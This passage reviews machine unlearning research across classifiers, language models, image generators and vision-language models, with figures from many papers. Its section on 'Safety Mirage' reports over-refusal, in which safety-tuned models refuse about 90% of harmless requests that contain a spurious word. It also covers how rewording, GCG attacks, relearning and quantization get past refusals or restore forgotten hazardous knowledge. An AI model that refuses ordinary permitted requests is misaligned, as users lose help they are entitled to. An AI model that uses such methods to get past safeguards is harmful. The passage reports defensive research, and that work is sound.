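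Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, found further problems with the usual tests. Most studies delete random images, which the model has often barely memorised. The team instead mixed strongly memorised images with random ones and attacked only the memorised ones. Against a method based on gradient ascent, the attack identified at least 20% of them on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while wrongly flagging only 1% of unseen images. A model can match a retrained one's accuracy and still treat individual images differently. The team, whose tests included the sparsity method, concluded that most approximate methods do not come close to retraining.

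Deleted data can also leave traces that appear only when someone trains the model further. *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (2025) reports that during this training, a model's error on deleted images drops sharply while its error on unseen images stays steady. Anyone who can download and fine-tune a model could look for this difference.

These criticisms matter less for backdoors, because a defender can insert the trigger and see whether it still works. For privacy, the sparsity results show that a model behaves much like a retrained one on average, which isn't enough to promise any one customer that her photographs have left no trace in it.

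### The method as a baseline

Researchers still compare new unlearning methods with the sparsity method. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) includes it among ten baselines and adds U-LiRA to the older tests, which remain common. *WSS-CL* (2025) measures unlearning accuracy, membership inference and run time, and *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) still removes a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from ResNet-18.

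*Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent comparison. On CIFAR-10, the original model recognised 98.34% of the forget set and the retrained model 81.24%. The sparsity method lowered this to 86.52%. Only one of the older approximate methods came closer to retraining, and it lost far more test accuracy. The sparsity method took 66 seconds, compared with 230 for retraining, so it saved much less time than in Jia and colleagues' tests. The paper's own method reached 82.25% in 7 seconds.

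On CIFAR-100 with VGG-16, the sparsity method hardly forgot anything. It still recognised 96.94% of the forget set, while the retrained model recognised 58.72%. Most of the other older methods did no better. In a test on faces, it completely forgot one person but had the lowest accuracy of any method on the people it was supposed to remember. Plain fine-tuning forgot that person just as completely and lost much less accuracy on the others. Li and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and better tuning might have helped sparsity-aware unlearning, which is sensitive to the choice of γ.

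They also ran U-LiRA on the CIFAR-10 models. Their own method was harder to attack than the older ones, including the sparsity method, but the attacker still achieved an AUROC of 0.749, where 0.5 is guessing.

Some researchers no longer use the tests on which the sparsity method did best. In *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested the removal of whole classes on larger image collections instead of CIFAR, because CIFAR now poses little challenge and new methods bring only small gains on it. They left the sparsity method out of their main comparisons.

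## Unlearning in language, image and vision-language models

A company that has to delete a customer's photographs from a classifier knows which files to remove, but it is harder to identify what to remove from a chatbot that can recite passages from a novel, because the chatbot may have learned them from reviews, fan sites and news articles as well as from the book. Yao co-wrote three papers on unlearning in models that generate text or images: a review of work on language models, a test set for image generators, and a safety method for vision-language models.

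### What a language model should forget

*Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu et al., 2024) reviewed this research and argued that much of it left the boundary between forgetting and remembering unclear. The review was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Two of its 14 authors are named Y. Yao: Yuguang Yao, listed seventh, and Yuanshun Yao of ByteDance Research. The selected publications on Yuguang Yao's homepage include neither this review nor the paper on image generators.

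The review distinguishes removing the influence of particular data, which matters most for copyright, from removing a capability, which matters most for safety. A developer who wants a model to stop explaining how to make a weapon probably can't list every document the model learned this from. The forget set is then a sample of texts on the topic, which need not come from the training data, and the unlearning has to extend to similar texts.

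How far unlearning should extend is often unclear. One of the team's examples is a model that should forget economics but keep econometrics. Because facts can also imply one another, a model that has to forget where someone lives may also need to forget which school her children attend.

A common way to set up the problem is to look for weights θ that minimise

E_f[ℓ(y_f | x; θ)] + λ E_r[ℓ(y | x; θ)]

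The first term is the average loss on the forget set, where x is a request and y_f is the answer the developer wants from now on. The second is the average loss on the retain set, with its usual answers y, and λ sets the weight of this term. y_f is hard to choose. An earlier project on Harry Potter replaced "Quidditch" with "Skyball", but invented answers are hard to tell from a model's ordinary mistakes. Refusals are clearer, but the model can start refusing requests it should answer. Some methods specify no new answer and only train the model away from the old one.

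Testing is also harder than with image classifiers, because retraining a large language model for comparison usually costs too much. A benchmark called TOFU avoids this problem by using questions about invented authors. Because these authors were not in any model's original training data, researchers can train one copy of a model on all of them and another on only some, and use the second copy as the retrained reference. Liu and colleagues also want tests that use paraphrases, several steps of reasoning and other languages, since unlearning done only in English may not carry over. Membership inference, a standard test for image classifiers, works poorly on large language models.

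The team doubts that prompts and filters make a model forget, because they leave its weights unchanged. Changing the weights doesn't guarantee forgetting either. The review cites cases in which forgotten material returned after a little further training, or after the weights were stored at lower precision.

### Removing styles and objects from an image generator

An artist may want an image generator to stop imitating her style, but the generator should still be able to draw dogs in other styles. *UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024), on which Yao is fourth of 11 authors, introduced a test set for this problem. None of the ten earlier studies the team examined had measured what else a model lost when it forgot a style.

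The team collected 400 photographs, 20 for each of 20 kinds of object, and used a commercial photo-editing service to redraw each one in 60 styles, producing 24,000 images with known styles and objects. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used diffusion model, on the images and trained a classifier to recognise the styles and objects. After unlearning, the classifier labels the model's output. Before unlearning, it correctly identified the style of 98% of generated images, whereas a similar classifier trained on real paintings was right for only a little over half.

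The table shows results for five of the nine unlearning methods, in per cent. "Forgotten" is the share of images that the classifier no longer assigns to the removed style or object, and the other columns show how often the generator still gets other requests right.

| Method | Style forgotten | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object forgotten | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
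| ESD | 98.58 | 80.97 | 93.96 | 92.15 | 55.78 | 44.23 |
| UCE | 98.40 | 60.22 | 47.71 | 94.31 | 39.35 | 34.67 |
| CA | 60.82 | 96.01 | 92.70 | 46.67 | 90.11 | 81.97 |
| EDiff | 92.42 | 73.91 | 98.93 | 86.67 | 94.03 | 48.48 |
| SalUn | 86.26 | 90.39 | 95.08 | 86.91 | 96.35 | 99.59 |

ESD and UCE removed styles almost equally well, but after UCE the generator drew fewer than half of the requested objects correctly. Of the nine methods, only SalUn scored above 80% on all six measures. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing a style harms objects more than other styles, and that removing an object harms styles more than other objects. This is true in 14 of their 18 comparisons, and the four exceptions include both of the comparisons for SalUn.

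The methods also fail in different ways. When prompted for an object that ESD had removed, the generator usually produced shapes like waves or foliage, which the classifier labelled as sea or trees, so ESD was bad at removing the sea. SalUn replaced removed objects with a wider variety of others.

All nine methods did worse on harder tests. Adversarial prompts, which attackers design to bring back removed content, pushed every method's forgetting score below 60%. The team also tried to remove single combinations, such as dogs in the style of Van Gogh. ESD removed 91.42% of these, but the generator then drew other objects in the same style correctly only 4.88% of the time. When the team removed six styles one after another, some earlier ones began to return. With UCE, the average score for content the generator should have kept fell from 81.42% to 29.38% at the second removal. These results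 all come from Stable Diffusion text-to-image models, so other kinds of generator may behave differently.

### Refusals that depended on wording

In *Safety Mirage* (2025), Yiwei Chen, Yao and four colleagues used unlearning to stop vision-language models from answering harmful requests. Chen and Yao, the first two authors, contributed equally, and the paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026.

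Developers often make such models safer through safety fine-tuning, which trains them on harmful requests paired with refusals. The training minimises

ℓ_u(θ; D_u) + γ ℓ_r(θ; D_r)

D_u is a set of harmful requests with their images, and D_r is a set of harmless ones. The loss ℓ_u is small when the model refuses the harmful requests, ℓ_r is small when it answers the harmless ones normally, and γ sets the balance between the two losses.

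Because this formula doesn't require the model to respond to the harm itself, the model can lower its loss by reacting to a word that appears mostly alongside refusals. For example, if every harmful request in the training data ended with "thanks" and no harmless one did, the trained model might refuse to name the breed of a dog in a photograph because the user wrote "thanks".

Chen and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in VLGuard, a popular safety training set, where one ordinary word appeared only in harmful requests. After training on VLGuard, a model refused about 90% of harmless requests containing that word. In one example the team examined closely, masking the word made a refusal less likely, which suggests that the word was responsible. Because of the same flaw, rewording a harmful request could also get past the refusals. The team compares the learned shortcut to a backdoor,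 although nobody planted it.

### Two unlearning methods: NPO and RMU

To avoid the shortcut, the team kept the two-part formula but stopped using refusals as the target in ℓ_u. They tried two replacements from research on language models.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the model move away from its original behaviour on harmful requests. Let r be the probability that the model now assigns to the unwanted text, divided by the probability that the original model assigned to it. The loss can be written as

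ℓ_u = (2/β) ln(1 + r^β)

averaged over the harmful examples. The team set β to 0.6. At the start r is 1 and the loss is 2.31. If the probability falls to a tenth of its original value, the loss is 0.75, and at a hundredth it is 0.20. There is less and less to gain from pushing further. Gradient ascent has no such brake and can ruin a language model.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. Its loss is the average of

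‖M_θ(x) − c·v‖₂²

M_θ(x) is the list of values that the model computes in certain layers when it reads a harmful request x together with a harmful answer. The vector v is random, and c, set at 10, controls its length. Training moves the values towards this random target, so the later layers receive little meaningful information.

The retain loss ℓ_r is meant to preserve everything the model should not forget. With RMU, one term of this loss keeps the model's internal activations for harmless requests close to those of the original model. That term was often not enough, and models became unstable or collapsed during training, so the team added the ordinary training loss on harmless examples.

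The approach, which Chen and colleagues call label-free, still requires someone to sort the requests into harmful and harmless. The uneven wording remains in the data, which a model could learn to connect with forgetting instead of refusing. Their results suggest this may still happen to a small extent.

### Results on safety and over-refusal

The team tested the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model. These results are for the smaller version on VLGuard, in per cent. "Mixed" safety fine-tuning adds the safety examples to the model's general training, and "post-hoc" fine-tuning uses them afterwards. The last column is accuracy on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images.

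| Model | Harmful requests answered | The same, reworded | Harmless requests refused | The same, reworded | VQAv2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.25 | 90.27 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 78.53 |
| Mixed safety fine-tuning | 0.23 | 54.98 | 4.48 | 91.76 | 78.23 |
| Post-hoc safety fine-tuning | 0.23 | 46.83 | 2.69 | 90.83 | 78.03 |
| NPO | 2.49 | 12.92 | 2.51 | 11.69 | 77.34 |
| RMU | 1.29 | 10.18 | 1.25 | 7.56 | 77.04 |

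With the original wording, safety fine-tuning blocks slightly more harmful requests than unlearning. After rewording, unlearning performs far better on both measures, but it lowers accuracy by one to two points. The figures for reworded harmful requests allow three attempts per request. With one attempt, the mixed model answered 24.66% of them and the RMU model answered 5.06%.

In the abstract, Chen and colleagues report that unlearning cuts attack success by up to 60.27% and needless refusals by over 84.20%. Both figures match percentage-point gaps between RMU and a safety fine-tuned model on reworded prompts. The first is 69.23 minus 8.96, from the larger LLaVA with post-hoc fine-tuning, and the second is 91.76 minus 7.56, from the table above. The baseline is therefore a model that already had safety training, not the original model, which hardly ever refused a harmless request from VLGuard.

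The advantage was smaller on SPA-VL, a dataset that the team used only for testing these models. After rewording, the RMU model answered 22.64% of harmful requests, compared with 32.96% for post-hoc fine-tuning. The difference in over-refusal remained large, with the post-hoc model refusing every reworded harmless request and the RMU model refusing 19.24%. Against GCG, an attack that searches automatically for text that breaks a model's defences, safety fine-tuning worked nearly as well as unlearning (4.07% for post-hoc and 2.26% for RMU).

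The team also tried retraining LLaVA after removing unsafe examples from its training data. This made almost no difference, and the model still answered 65.66% of harmful requests in their original wording. The language model inside LLaVA had already been trained separately, possibly on harmful material.

RMU rarely makes a model refuse. For harmful requests in their original wording, 93.96% of replies were irrelevant, with no explanation to the user, and only 4.75% were refusals. The irrelevant replies also complicate the scoring. Another AI model judged whether each reply addressed the request, and its instructions covered detail, clarity and grammar but not harm. A clumsy reply could therefore have counted as safe even if it contained something useful to an attacker. For harmless requests, the team counted refusals, so the over-refusal figure would have missed irrelevant answers, although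 the accuracy figures suggest that these were uncommon on ordinary questions.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two model sizes and that standard safety benchmarks may not reflect the variety of real use. They also warn that unlearning too aggressively could make a model less useful and that someone could use the technique to suppress content.

Later work has accepted the problem identified in *Safety Mirage* more readily than its proposed solution, unlearning. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) agrees that safety fine-tuning can tie refusals to wording, but argues that existing safety methods treat symptoms, and proposes training on threat-related images without explicit safety labels. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites *Safety Mirage* and continues with unlearning. Protection learned from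 text may also fail to extend to images, a pattern that *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) finds across several earlier studies. Chen and colleagues' results partly address this concern. On FigStep, a benchmark that puts the harmful text inside the image, the RMU model answered 4% of requests, or 10% after rewording, compared with 62% and 86% for the original model.

### Whether the forgetting lasts

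*Safety Mirage* does not test whether the harmful knowledge returns after further training or compression. Research on language models, some of it by Yao's former colleagues, gives reason to worry about both.

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, used NPO to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a 7-billion-parameter language model. Sijia Liu is the last author. After unlearning, the model scored 26% on a multiple-choice test, about the same as guessing. The team then briefly trained it on some of the forgotten texts, and its accuracy rose to 43% with 20 texts and 63% with 60, close to its level before unlearning.

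Their remedy borrows from the defence against adversarial examples. It chooses weights θ that minimise

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ) + λ ℓ_r(θ)

Here δ is a small change to the weights, no larger than ρ, whereas in Yao's early papers it was a small change to an image. ℓ_f is the forget loss and ℓ_r the retain loss. Training searches for the weight change that would most undo the forgetting, and adjusts the weights so that the forgetting survives it. With this training, accuracy was only 30% after relearning from 20 texts but reached 55% after 60, so the method mainly slows relearning rather than preventing it. RMU preserved more general ability than NPO did, but it was less resistant to relearning than this strengthened version of NPO.

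*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can also undo unlearning unintentionally. It cites a 2024 study by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger in which attacks recovered more than 88% of the supposedly removed knowledge. Relearning matters most for models that anyone can download. A company that keeps its weights private can control who trains the model, though its own later updates could still bring the knowledge back.

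Quantization, which compresses a model by rounding its weights, can also undo unlearning. If the allowed values are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both round to 0.5 and the change disappears. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, found that ordinary unlearning often makes changes too small to survive 4-bit quantization. Putting the changes into LoRA's added weights preserved more of the effect. Yao's two pending patents on unlearning involve the same techniques.

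Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, report that quantization harms forgetting more than it harms general ability. Their method updates only the layers most important for forgetting, and it withstood quantization much better. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), a new method's score for reciting forgotten news articles rose by 4.69 points after 4-bit quantization, to a still low 5.79. Its scores on forgotten books did not rise. The problem therefore depends on the unlearning method and may be fixable.

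Even without changing the weights, a user can ask the same question many times. Researchers usually test unlearning with the model's single most probable answer, whereas chatbots normally pick words partly at random. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, whose co-authors include Liu and Yiwei Chen, measured the most revealing of k answers:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

Each S is 1 if an answer reveals the forgotten fact and 0 if it doesn't, so leak@k is the chance that at least one of the k answers reveals it. If every answer had an independent 2% chance of leaking, the chance over 128 answers would be 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92%. These are some of the results on TOFU's invented authors, with a small language model set to answer with a lot of randomness:

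| Model | One answer | Best of 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO, a later variant | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| RULE, the team's method | 0.001 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. But a model retrained without the facts to be forgotten still "leaks" them for 62% of questions, presumably by guessing, which weakens that conclusion, at least for TOFU. NPO leaks more than the retrained model, but BLUR-NPO leaks less. RULE repeatedly samples answers, adds the revealing ones to the forget set and unlearns again. It leaks far less than the retrained model, which is useful for safety but goes beyond the usual aim of matching that model.

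On questions about hazardous biology, RMU also leaked more as the number of random answers grew. NPO did not leak, but it damaged the model so much that its free-form answers were gibberish.

Researchers still disagree about how to measure unlearning. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field as in its early stages, with basic problems in defining and evaluating unlearning. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) applied 20 measures to 150 unlearned models and checked how each measure changed after quantization and relearning. Some common scores dropped for many models after quantization, so quantization can damage a model's answers as well as restore forgotten ones.

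Researchers now run similar checks on models that handle images. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) aims to permanently remove false descriptions from multimodal models by adapting the idea of forgetting that survives small weight changes. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) includes quantization and relearning tests. The relearning test gives the same forgotten examples to the unlearned model and to a model trained only on the retain set. If both learn them equally fast, the unlearned model's recovery is not evidence that it had kept anything.
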